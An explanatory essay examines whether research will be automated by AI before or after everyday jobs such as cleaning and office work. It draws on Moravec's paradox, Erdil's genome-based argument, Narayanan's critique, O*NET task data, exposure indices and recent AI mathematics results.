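# Is research harder to automate than everyday work?

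## What does it mean to say that research is harder to automate than everyday work?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Looms and assembly-line robots took over physical work, and from the 1970s computers took over much clerical work. The current debate is about artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write, code and operate a computer. Economists, forecasters and AI companies disagree about the order in which AI will take over different kinds of work, and they disagree most about research.

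Research and development (R&D) is organised work to produce new knowledge, methods or products. It covers laboratory science, mathematics, engineering and AI research, which means research and engineering that improves AI systems. Everyday work is common paid or household work that needs no advanced training, such as cleaning, caring, driving, selling or office administration. Many people hold the research-last view, expecting AI to take over everyday work early and research late because research is complex and common tasks are simple. On the research-first view, AI will take over research, or at least AI research, before most everyday work. Its supporters argue that common tasks are simple only for humans. A hotel cleaner copes with a different mess in every room, whereas much research is done with symbols on a screen.

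*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, makes a more careful case for putting research last. It rejects the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else", arguing that a researcher's job requires so many different abilities that a system with all of them could already do most other jobs, including those of shop workers and estate agents. A computer proof of a famous theorem undermines the popular argument, which relies on research being complex, but barely affects this one, because a proof is one task and Epoch AI's claim is about the whole job.

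### Three meanings of "harder"

"Harder to automate" can mean that AI cannot yet do the task, that AI cannot yet do the whole job, or that AI can do the work but costs more than a person. A task is one unit of work, and a job is the set of tasks one person is responsible for. The choice of meaning changes how proving a theorem, booking a trip for a demanding client and cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen rank from easiest to hardest to automate. The job descriptions used here come from O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor.

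If we compare only the tasks, proving a theorem is the one AI has most clearly mastered. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and found the steps valid. The blogger djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the preceding few months.

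Some of these results are less solid than they look. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge had then found a mismatch between the written paper and the computer-checkable version of the proof, written in Lean. But Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a correct solution. Even with these problems, the results count against the claim that hard theorems are beyond AI.

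Planning a trip is hard to automate, even though searching flights, comparing hotels and filling in forms all happen on a computer. The difficulty is the client, who asks for "somewhere quiet", changes the dates twice and expects the assistant to remember that she hates early departures. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* uses "messiness" to describe settings like this, where instructions are ambiguous and the outcome matters more than the steps. No program can check an itinerary the way Lean checks a proof. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematics and still be bad at planning a wedding.

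Working in an unfamiliar kitchen also poses a physical problem. A robot must recognise objects it has not encountered before and handle each with the right force. Moravec's paradox is the observation that this kind of perception and movement is harder for machines than reasoning. Much of the difficulty comes from the kitchen being unfamiliar. A dishwasher cleans plates well because a person has put them in a fixed rack, but a robot in a stranger's kitchen has no such help.

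Whole research jobs include much more than discovery. O*NET's *Mathematicians* entry lists twelve tasks, and only about three of them concern finding new mathematics. The rest include mentoring, reading journals, presenting at conferences, building models for business or engineering, and designing and breaking codes. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician with 45 years in the field argues that mathematics consists of understanding why proofs work and applying them in new contexts. He estimates that the Riemann proof runs to roughly 250,000 pages, which leaves mathematicians a lot to understand.

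Arranging a trip is a small part of an executive assistant's week. "Make travel arrangements for executives" is one of 23 tasks in O*NET's entry for *Executive Secretaries and Executive Administrative Assistants*, along with greeting visitors, taking minutes, processing payroll and supervising clerical staff. Eighty per cent of the people surveyed report constant contact with others.

Cleaning may be both the hardest of these three tasks to automate and the one where a machine that mastered the task would be closest to doing the whole job. O*NET's *Maids and Housekeeping Cleaners* entry has 20 tasks, nearly all of which involve moving, wiping, sorting or carrying things, so a robot that could clean any kitchen could probably do most of the others as well. A machine that proves theorems, by contrast, is a long way from doing everything a mathematician does.

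Then there is cost. Suppose a person needs *h* hours at an hourly wage *w*. An attempt by the machine costs *c*, checking the result costs *v*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. After a failure the person does the work from scratch. With the machine the expected cost is *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*wh*, and without it the cost is *wh*, so the machine pays only if

*c* + *v* < *p* × *wh*.

An executive assistant earning the median wage of $35.70 an hour costs $71.40 for a two-hour booking. If a machine gets half its bookings right and the assistant spends half an hour checking each one, the machine must cost less than $17.85 per attempt to save money. The formula also understates the cost of using the machine, because it assumes that someone catches every failure in time, and a missed flight can cost more than booking again. The limit is lower for cleaning a kitchen. Cleaners earn a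 median of $16.66 an hour according to O*NET, so even a flawless robot that needed no supervision would have to cost less than that per hour of cleaning, including purchase and repairs.

Lean makes the steps of a proof easy to check, and proving a theorem without AI may take a specialist years. But the AI may also need a lot of working time. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 cooperating AI agents to work on Navier-Stokes for just under four days, which is a little under 960,000 agent-hours for one result.

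Wages show where a given machine would pay soonest. They do not show how much money there is to save in total, and the two measures point in opposite directions:

| Occupation (US, 2024) | Preparation needed | Median hourly wage | People employed | Rough annual payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | Extensive | $58.50 | 2,400 | $0.3 billion |
| Executive assistants | Medium | $35.70 | 502,800 | $37 billion |
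| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | Little or none | $16.66 | 1,356,800 | $47 billion |

The payroll column is simply the median annual wage times the number of people, so it is good only for orders of magnitude.

Cost also depends on what else the computing power could be used for. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, whose paper Fortune (2026) described, assumes that computing power will go to "bottleneck" work, which the economy cannot grow without, and that people will keep doing some of the other, "supplementary" work even where AI could do it. He counts advancing science as bottleneck work, along with energy and national security, but academic research as supplementary, along with hospitality and customer support.

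### Why "routine" does not mean "everyday"

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the labour economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) set out an influential theory of which work computers take over. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and keeping records are routine in this sense. Driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a cheque are not, although most adults do both with little effort, because nobody at the time could write down the rules they were following. Such tasks rest on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words.

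The theory predicts that computers will replace people in routine tasks, whether clerical (calculation, repetitive customer service) or manual (sorting, repetitive assembly). They should make people more productive in nonroutine tasks that involve thinking or dealing with others, such as forming hypotheses, diagnosing patients or managing staff. They should do little to replace or help people in nonroutine manual work, such as janitorial services and truck driving.

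Autor and his co-authors tested this on American jobs from 1960 to 1998. They scored each kind of task against its 1960 distribution, so every average starts at 50. By 1998 the average for routine cognitive tasks had dropped to 44.4, while nonroutine analytic tasks had risen to 58.7 and nonroutine interactive tasks to 62.2. Computers had taken over much of what bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators used to do. Nonroutine manual work also shrank, to 41.3, but computers were probably not the main cause, because it fell fastest in the 1960s, before they had spread, and had almost stopped falling by the 1990s. Roughly speaking, that wave of automation reduced rule-based clerical work in the middle of the labour market but not professional or manual service work.

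Forming hypotheses and cleaning floors are both nonroutine tasks, so the theory cannot rank one as harder to automate than the other. Engineers also now train AI systems on examples instead of writing out the rules, so a lack of explicit rules no longer protects a task from automation. Autor and colleagues noted that pattern-learning software already existed in 2003, but it had played little part in the changes they were measuring.

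### How O*NET breaks jobs into tasks

Much of the later evidence on AI and work starts from a list of tasks. In the United States, the standard source for these lists is O*NET. Its 31.0 release contains 1,016 occupational titles and 18,838 task statements, or about twenty for each occupation with detailed data. Workers and occupational experts rate the tasks for importance, relevance and frequency.

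O*NET's *Task Statements* documentation classifies a task as "core" if at least 67 per cent of respondents call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale. All other tasks are "supplemental". Disinfecting equipment is supplemental for cleaners because too few of them do it, even though it has a higher importance score than emptying wastebaskets, which is core. The samples can be small. In the documentation's example, survey researchers, only 25 or 26 people rated each task.

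Researchers use these lists to measure exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the technology could do the whole job or what that would cost. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, objects that exposure measures treat tasks as separable, as if automating one had no effect on the value of the others, when a cook who follows most of a recipe has not made most of a meal. Past automation also gives some reason for caution about exposure scores. Tim Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose occupations changed differently even though they had similar routine tasks and met the same automation.

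Which tasks a study includes matters as much as how many. In a study reported by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, researchers took more than 3,000 tasks from Labor Department categories and collected over 17,000 evaluations from workers in the relevant jobs. They found AI improving broadly across tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps from failure to success. All the tasks were text-based, though, so the result applies to work like planning a trip or proving a theorem, but not to physical work in a kitchen.

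The standard task lists are also too coarse for AI research. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) points out that the first task listed for computer and information research scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe nearly everything they do. Epoch's alternative has more than sixty tasks in six categories. Its staff rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, and that a list of what human researchers do may include tasks AI systems might not need to do, such as writing summary memos for one another.

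### Research is not one kind of work

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a program can check a proof once someone has written it in a formal language. AI research also happens on computers, but its ideas usually have to pass an experimental test, and large experiments tie up expensive chips. The AI research tasks that Epoch AI lists include watching training runs for faults, keeping hardware clusters working, and matters of taste, such as whether a training recipe deserves a larger trial. Wet-laboratory biology involves living cells and chemicals, so it requires physical work and instruments as well as ideas. The medical scientist's task with the highest importance score is following safety procedures with toxic materials.

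Someone could consistently hold the research-first view about mathematics and the research-last view about biology. The proofs of late 2026 are strong evidence about mathematics. They are weaker evidence about AI research, though part of it resembles the mathematical optimisation that Understanding AI compares it to. They are almost no evidence about laboratory work that involves keeping cells alive.

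## Why do tasks that people find easy turn out to be hard for machines?

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, two other leading AI researchers, made similar points in the 1980s, but the observation is known as Moravec's paradox.

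The puzzle came out of disappointing experiments with robots. Moravec recounts in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that by 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good draughts. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Carnegie Mellon later built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but a person had to type in the moves. Machines that could find and move the pieces on an ordinary board were still complex and unreliable.

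Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and about level with a person at narrow kinds of reasoning, such as chess or proving theorems. He thought it was a million times less capable at common sense and at perceiving and moving in the real world. The popular version of the paradox usually leaves out common sense. Moravec illustrated the lack of it with a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of bicycles, people or diseases.

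Hans Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years our ancestors survived by seeing and moving well, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain isn't well organised for it. People overlook how impressive their eyesight and balance are because other people and most animals have them too. Reasoning feels difficult because people are bad at it, but they had nothing better to compare themselves with until computers arrived.

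Moravec thought that faster computers would close the gap. He compared the human retina with computer-vision programs, estimated that matching the retina would take a billion computations a second, and scaled this up to ten trillion (10¹³) for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s. In 1991 he had predicted that general-purpose robots would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients by about 2010, and that robots would reason as well as people in the 2030s. This order seems to conflict with his own paradox, and it turned out wrong, since AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics before cooking robots became common in homes.

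### Knowing more than we can tell

Another explanation, which does not depend on evolution, comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a friend's face, for example, but cannot write down instructions for doing it. In 2014 David Autor, one of the economists behind the theory of routine tasks, applied this point about tacit knowledge to automation and called it Polanyi's paradox. It helps explain why driving and other nonroutine tasks were hard to program for so long.

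Moravec's and Polanyi's arguments both suggest that walking and seeing should be hard for machines, because these skills are ancient and people can't put them into words. The arguments differ on choosing a promising research question. This skill is very recent in evolutionary terms, so Moravec's reasoning suggests that it should be fairly easy for machines. But experienced scientists can't fully explain how they choose, and students often learn to do so only by working alongside them, so Polanyi's reasoning suggests that it should be hard.

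Machine learning has made Polanyi's obstacle smaller because it learns from examples instead of written rules. But it needs enough examples, and the big advances in recognising images and speech came only after the internet had made large labelled collections available. So it now matters less whether people can state the rules for a task than whether they have left enough examples of it. They have done so for computer code, but probably not for scientific judgement, since published papers contain the ideas that worked and very few of the ones a researcher considered for ten minutes and dropped.

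In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, a review of four decades of economic thinking about technology and inequality, Autor himself puts AI in its own era, which he labels one of uncertainty. He does not simply extend the older theory of routine tasks to it.

### Erdil's argument from the size of the genome

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, set out a fuller version of the evolutionary explanation in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He didn't think a skill's age could fully explain how hard it is for machines, because basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do. His alternative starts from the size of the human genome and ends with a forecast of which work AI will automate first. He calls it speculative and says it rests on less evidence than he would like.

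It begins with how much the brain computes. The brain has about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, the connections between neurons, and on average each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If one firing does roughly the work of one multiplication and addition in an artificial neural network, the total is

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

That is similar to a single Nvidia H100, a chip that companies use to train and run AI models.

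Storing the strengths of all those connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at around 400 megabytes, though at two bits per base pair it would be 750. Either way, the brain holds more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome, which also has to describe the rest of the body. The genome therefore cannot list each connection and only has room for the brain's general architecture, the method by which it learns, and some instincts that all humans share. Erdil concludes that evolution resembles an engineer who designs a neural network and decides how to train it. The training itself happens during a person's life.

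This gives an estimate of how much training a person has had by the age of 30, which is about a billion (10⁹) seconds:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

Epoch AI attributes differences in performance between systems to computing power, data and algorithms. According to Erdil, the leading AI systems of late 2024 matched or beat the brain on computing power and had learned from much more data, so they would have been superhuman if their algorithms had been as efficient as the brain's. Since they weren't superhuman, the brain must have better algorithms, at least for some tasks. It has no such advantage on others. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, which no person can do.

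Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best at skills that natural selection has worked on for a long time and that greatly improved an animal's chances of leaving descendants. Time matters because selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely useful to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread through a laboratory population. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too recent to meet the first. Communication is old, but selection for it was weak until human culture took off, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species cannot.

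The claim about the genome is the most secure part of this argument, and it would hold even if the numbers were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The inference to better algorithms is less certain because it works by elimination, so it fails if the estimates of computing power or data are wrong. If a synapse does much more than one multiplication per firing, the brain has more computing power than Erdil allows, and its advantage may come from that. Moravec's figure of 10¹³ for the whole brain is ten to a thousand times lower than Erdil's, which suggests how uncertain such estimates are.

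The claim about data is clearly right for text. It is much more doubtful for handling objects, because nobody has collected recordings of touch and force on the scale of the text on the internet. Simulators can provide extra practice, though robots lose some of that skill in the real world (the sim-to-real gap). Robots may be clumsy mainly because they have had so little practice. If so, their clumsiness is weak evidence about evolution.

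Moravec's hardware forecast lends Erdil some support. If Erdil is right about the H100, hardware on the scale of the brain arrived roughly when Moravec predicted, though in expensive chips rather than cheap machines. Capable household robots did not arrive with it, so computing power can't have been the only thing missing.

### Which tasks Erdil expected to go first

Erdil also thinks the paradox surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than the typical person, or than themselves. Long and strong selection for an ability leaves everyone with about the same amount of it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons. The skills that evolution has selected for most therefore look easy, because everyone has them. People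 rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling their muscles, but Erdil believes the true order is the reverse.

This suggests a forecasting rule. The wider the gap between the median person and the best person with equal training time, the earlier AI should automate the task. Erdil treats the rule as one signal among several and says it doesn't always work well. He also expects AI to automate a task earlier when it can learn from far more examples than a person could see in a lifetime.

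| Work | Erdil's forecast | His reasons | Obstacles he mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning in maths and science, including AI research | Early | Recent skill; wide gaps between researchers | Little high-quality data |
| Software engineering | Early | Recent skill; wide gaps; lots of public code | None |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | No older than language; wide gaps; lots of data | Some art may need a human artist |
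| Parts of senior management that people can do remotely | Early, in part | Recent skill that people are bad at; very wide gaps | Very little data; social and legal reasons to keep a person in charge |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | Heavy demands on dexterity and perception | Not applicable |

Working in person isn't enough to put a job in the late group. Teachers and pharmacists mostly work face to face, but Erdil doesn't think their jobs need complex perception or movement. In management, he expects AI to make executives much more productive without replacing them.

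His claim is also about the reasoning tasks within research, so it is compatible with Epoch AI's separate argument that whole research jobs will be among the last to be automated. An AI system could do most of the abstract reasoning in a biology laboratory while people still do the experiments.

His forecast for mathematics has held up well. Less than two years after he published it, AI systems had solved dozens of open problems. This is good evidence against the view that hard reasoning would be automated last, but weaker evidence for the evolutionary explanation, because mathematics also suits machines in other ways. In particular, a computer can check a formal proof reliably and with little computation.

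### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he points out that nobody has tested it. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one against the other. The result would depend heavily on which tasks were in the sample.

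Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses. Others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting share prices and reading undeciphered scripts. Computer scientists have also proved that thousands of problems are "NP-complete", which is a strong mathematical reason to think they will always be hard for AI. Researchers seldom discuss the easy tasks, which are boring, or the hopeless ones, on which there is no progress to report. They discuss tasks on which people and machines differ, such as football, which is easy for people but hard for robots, and searching the web, which is easy for computers but hard for people.

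Considering only the tasks on which people and machines differ can be misleading. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Difficulty for people is then unrelated to difficulty for machines. If we drop the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, although the tasks themselves have not changed.

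Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, a 1970s system that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well in closed domains, such as chess, where someone can specify all the rules. They break down in open domains, where reasoning needs common sense, which the paradox itself counts as hard for AI. IBM's Watson was impressive in narrow demonstrations and then failed in real-world settings. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that nobody can learn it without the older abilities it depends on.

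He offers two reasons, neither biological, why reasoning might stay difficult in open domains. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which moves worked, but no one can give an AI system instant and accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. In medicine, an AI system cannot reason far beyond what people currently know about disease. Both limits also apply to human experts.

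His third point is about computer vision, which people used to cite as a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, suddenly made computers much better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but they had not yet thought of running them on graphics chips. People now cite robotics instead, and Narayanan warns that a breakthrough could come just as suddenly there. He calls it false comfort to assume that physical jobs are safe.

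Narayanan does not think society needs a better rule for predicting breakthroughs, because new technology spreads slowly enough for people to react to it. Factories took 40 years to switch from steam to electric power, and Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years before most people noticed them.

### What is left of the paradox

Narayanan's objection about sampling refutes the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is weaker against Moravec, who mainly compared formal reasoning with perception and movement. That comparison can hold even if thousands of dull tasks are easy for both people and machines. Moravec also conceded part of the point about open domains in 1991, when he put common sense in the same category as perception. But he went too far in *Mind Children* when he wrote that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult",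 because his evidence came from closed problems.

The neglected tasks are a bigger problem for Erdil's forecasting rule. Nearly all adults play noughts and crosses equally well, so the rule implies that the game should be hard for machines. But adults do equally well because the game is so simple that no one can be much better than anyone else. A narrow gap between people can mean that evolution has perfected a skill, or that the task leaves little room for skill. The rule has the opposite problem with picking shares. Some investors do far better than others, so the rule puts share picking among the first tasks to be automated, but Narayanan lists predicting share prices among the tasks that are hard for everybody.

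The order of past breakthroughs doesn't fit the evolutionary account very well either. Visual object recognition is far older than language and was under far stronger selection, yet computers became good at it about a decade before chatbots became fluent. Erdil can fairly reply that labelled photographs were plentiful by then, and his theory does include data, but then data explains the order here rather than evolution. If he can choose either factor after the event, the theory can explain almost any order.

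People judge difficulty largely by comparing themselves with one another, which is a poor guide to what will be difficult for machines. The popular argument that AI must automate research last because research is complex therefore fails, but this doesn't show that research will come first. Whether people have left enough examples to learn from, and whether a machine can get quick feedback on its attempts, look like better predictors than how long ago a skill evolved.

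Mathematics can't show whether Erdil or Narayanan is right, because it is both a recent skill and a closed domain. Running a company would be a better test. Erdil expects AI to take on substantial parts of senior management fairly early, whereas Narayanan thinks people who expect AI to be superhuman at running a company soon are generalising from chess. The same disagreement applies to empirical science, where a program cannot check the answer.

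### An exposure index built on the paradox

Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics turned Erdil's argument into scores for American jobs in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). Most exposure measures are based on what AI can do when they are created, so they go out of date. Schaal wanted to measure how automatable each task is in principle. He asked three language models (OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) to score about 19,000 O*NET tasks 0, 1 or 2 on each of four measures, with 2 being the most automatable.

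| Measure | What earns a 2 | What earns a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance variance | Equally trained workers differ greatly, as in devising trading algorithms | They perform about the same, as in routine blood draws |
| Data abundance | Many digital examples exist, as for debugging software | Hardly any exist, as for adjusting machinery by feel |
| Tacit knowledge | Beginners can do it, as with typing in data from paper forms | It takes years of experience, as with inspecting venues for events |
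| Algorithmic efficiency gap | The brain has little advantage, as in writing software documentation | The brain has a large advantage, as in repairing plumbing |

The score for an occupation is the average of the four measures across its tasks, with core tasks counting double:

*E* = Σ *w* × (*PV* + *DA* + *TK* + *AG*) / 4 ÷ Σ *w*,

where the letters in brackets stand for the measures in the order of the table, and *w* is 2 for a core task and 1 for any other. Take an invented job with one core task that scores 2, 2, 0 and 1, and one supplemental task that scores 0, 0, 2 and 0. The tasks average 1.25 and 0.5, and the job scores (2 × 1.25 + 0.5) / 3 = 1.

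The most exposed occupations were online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers, market research analysts and pharmacy technicians. The least exposed were riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, roustabouts on oil and gas fields, and workers who repair furnace linings. Among broad categories, management, STEM and the sciences scored highest, and maintenance, farming and construction lowest. Exposure generally rose with wages. This seems to support the research-first view, at least for tasks, although online merchants also scored high because some everyday selling is just as digital as research.

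Schaal sees his results as consistent with Moravec's paradox and notes that they closely match Erdil's list of tasks to be automated early. This is weak evidence, because he built the measures from Erdil's theory. He told the models that wide variation between workers and plentiful data make a task more automatable, and they gave high scores to work with those features, so the match shows that they followed his instructions. Testing the theory would require comparing the scores with what machines actually take over, and Schaal's index has no data on that. He acknowledges that the examples in his instructions may have influenced the ratings. One of them, the trading algorithm, is close to the share-price prediction that Narayanan considers hard for everyone.

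The instructions also differ from Erdil on abstract reasoning, which matters for research. They list "creative synthesis and abstraction" among the human brain's advantages, while Erdil argues that abstract reasoning is too recent for the brain to be especially good at it. Science scored highly anyway, so other features of scientific work must have outweighed that advantage.

Schaal puts more weight on the agreement between his index and the one Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, which rated whether a large language model could halve the time a task takes. The two indices have a correlation of 0.72, although the instructions to the raters were very different. But in Schaal's own regression, which also controls for older indices, a one-unit increase in the Eloundou score goes with an increase of 1.06 in his algorithmic efficiency score, 0.74 in data abundance, and only 0.18 in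 performance variance. This suggests that the indices agree mostly about which work is digital and well documented. They agree least on variance, the measure closest to Moravec's paradox.

The ratings also have problems. Ratings from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models agreed fairly closely (a correlation of 0.81), but Gemini's had a correlation of only 0.60 with those from OpenAI's model, and Gemini returned usable ratings for only about 60 per cent of tasks. Gemini also gave high exposure scores to nearly every job with "technician" in the title, from forest technicians to library technicians. Schaal suspects this explains why pharmacy technicians ranked near the top. He did not have people check the ratings, and relied on Eloundou's finding that human and AI raters broadly agree.

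The tacit knowledge scores are the most interesting for research because they tend to be opposite to the other three. Jobs that look automatable because they are digital, well documented and full of variation tend to need the most experience and pay more. Averaging the four scores hides this disagreement between Moravec and Polanyi. A job could get a middling result because every measure is middling, or because it is easy to automate by Moravec's reasoning and hard by Polanyi's. Schaal has published the scores for every task, so other researchers can compare each measure separately with the tasks that employers hand over to AI from now on.

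## What is the case that research will be automated last?

People often argue that research will be automated last because it is complex. Few people can do it well, those who can have trained for years, and even the best often fail.

Chess shows what is wrong with this argument. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, early AI researchers worked on chess because they thought it was among the hardest things people do and part of what made humans unique. But computers became better at it than anyone, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Tasks that people find easy can take much longer to automate. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but took until the 2010s to match people at outlining each cat in a photograph.

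Chess and formal mathematics are closed domains. Other research is often hard because it is open-ended. Nobody can list all the experiments a biologist might run, and experts can disagree for years about whether a particular experiment was worth running.

Complexity is also only one of the obstacles to automating a job. In a 2026 working paper, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had language models score O\*NET tasks from 0 to 4 for cognitive complexity, the difficulty of deploying a machine, and legal or institutional restrictions. Proving a theorem would score high for complexity and low for difficulty of deployment, while bathing a hospital patient would score roughly the reverse. It isn't obvious which task would be automated first.

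### Research as a job that needs many abilities

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a better case in their 2025 Epoch AI essay, which rejects the idea of automating science first. Their argument depends on how many different abilities a researcher needs, not on how hard any one of them is. Besides reasoning, a researcher has to use ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues, keep a complicated project on course for a long time and handle physical equipment. They think that by the time an AI system can do all this well, AI will probably have automated a large share of more routine jobs.

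Let *R* be the set of abilities a research job needs and *E* the set an everyday job needs. A system can do a whole job only if it has every ability in that job's set. If *R* contains all of *E*, any system that can do the research job can also do the everyday job, so the research job cannot be automated first. The argument requires *R* to be large and to contain *E*.

Erdil and Barnett's evidence is about the size of *R*. They took the 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists and asked whether someone could do each one by abstract reasoning alone, meaning with only linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities. This includes writing reports, coding and proving theorems.

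| Importance (out of 100) | Task of medical scientists, shortened | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Follow safety procedures with toxic materials | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides, parasites and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of diseases and treatments | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise drug doses, immunisation methods and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
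| 78 | Develop methods, instruments and procedures, analyse data and present findings | No |
| 78 | Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study health and physiological processes | No |
| 75 | Write and publish journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate the causes, progress and spread of diseases | No |
| 70 | Use equipment such as electron microscopes | No |
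| 67 | Confer with health departments and industry on standards | Yes |
| 60 | Advise physicians, educators and others on medical applications | Yes |

Erdil and Barnett judged that reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks, and for only one of the five most important. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of the time, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex use of a computer, and those that need someone to be physically present. They concluded that much of research involves physical work or acting independently over a long period.

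### How far to trust the labels

These labels are guesses, as Erdil and Barnett say themselves, and some look wrong by their own definition. Planning a study is mostly language and logic, so it should arguably be a yes. They may have been thinking of the coordination it takes, but conferring with health departments also takes coordination, and they marked that yes. Developing methods and investigating how a disease spreads also involve a lot of data analysis, which AI systems now do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, lists analysing scientific data among the model's abilities.

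Other labels seem to overstate what AI can do. Teaching laboratory procedures to technicians requires showing them what to do with their hands, and standardising a drug dose requires results from patients. Depending on which way we change the doubtful labels, four to nine tasks need only reasoning, including zero to two of the top five.

Despite this uncertainty, handling toxic materials, preparing tissue and running instruments are physical tasks under any interpretation, and one such task is enough to stop software from doing the whole job. The table is good evidence that reasoning won't be enough for all of a medical scientist's work, though it is weak evidence about what share AI could do.

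The GPT-4.5 labels for computer use are the most out of date. In 2025 AI had serious difficulty with tasks that required clicking through unfamiliar software. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. This is the company's own figure, and it leaves room for failure, but AI clearly has less difficulty with computer use than it did. Office jobs also depend on it, so this progress brings AI closer to automating both research and office work and doesn't change which comes first.

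Erdil has himself warned against forecasting from what AI can do now. In Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, he cites Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who argued in 2013 that computerisation would depend on programmers' ability to plan explicitly for every contingency. Later developments in AI proved this wrong. Erdil's table with Barnett is less open to this criticism because it describes what the work requires, but concluding that AI will do some work late because it needs more than reasoning still depends on which abilities AI lacks today.

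### Which everyday jobs the argument covers

The argument also needs *R* to contain *E*, which is true of some everyday jobs but not others. It is roughly true of office work. An executive assistant has to understand vague instructions, use software, remember what happened last month and deal with people, and so does almost any researcher.

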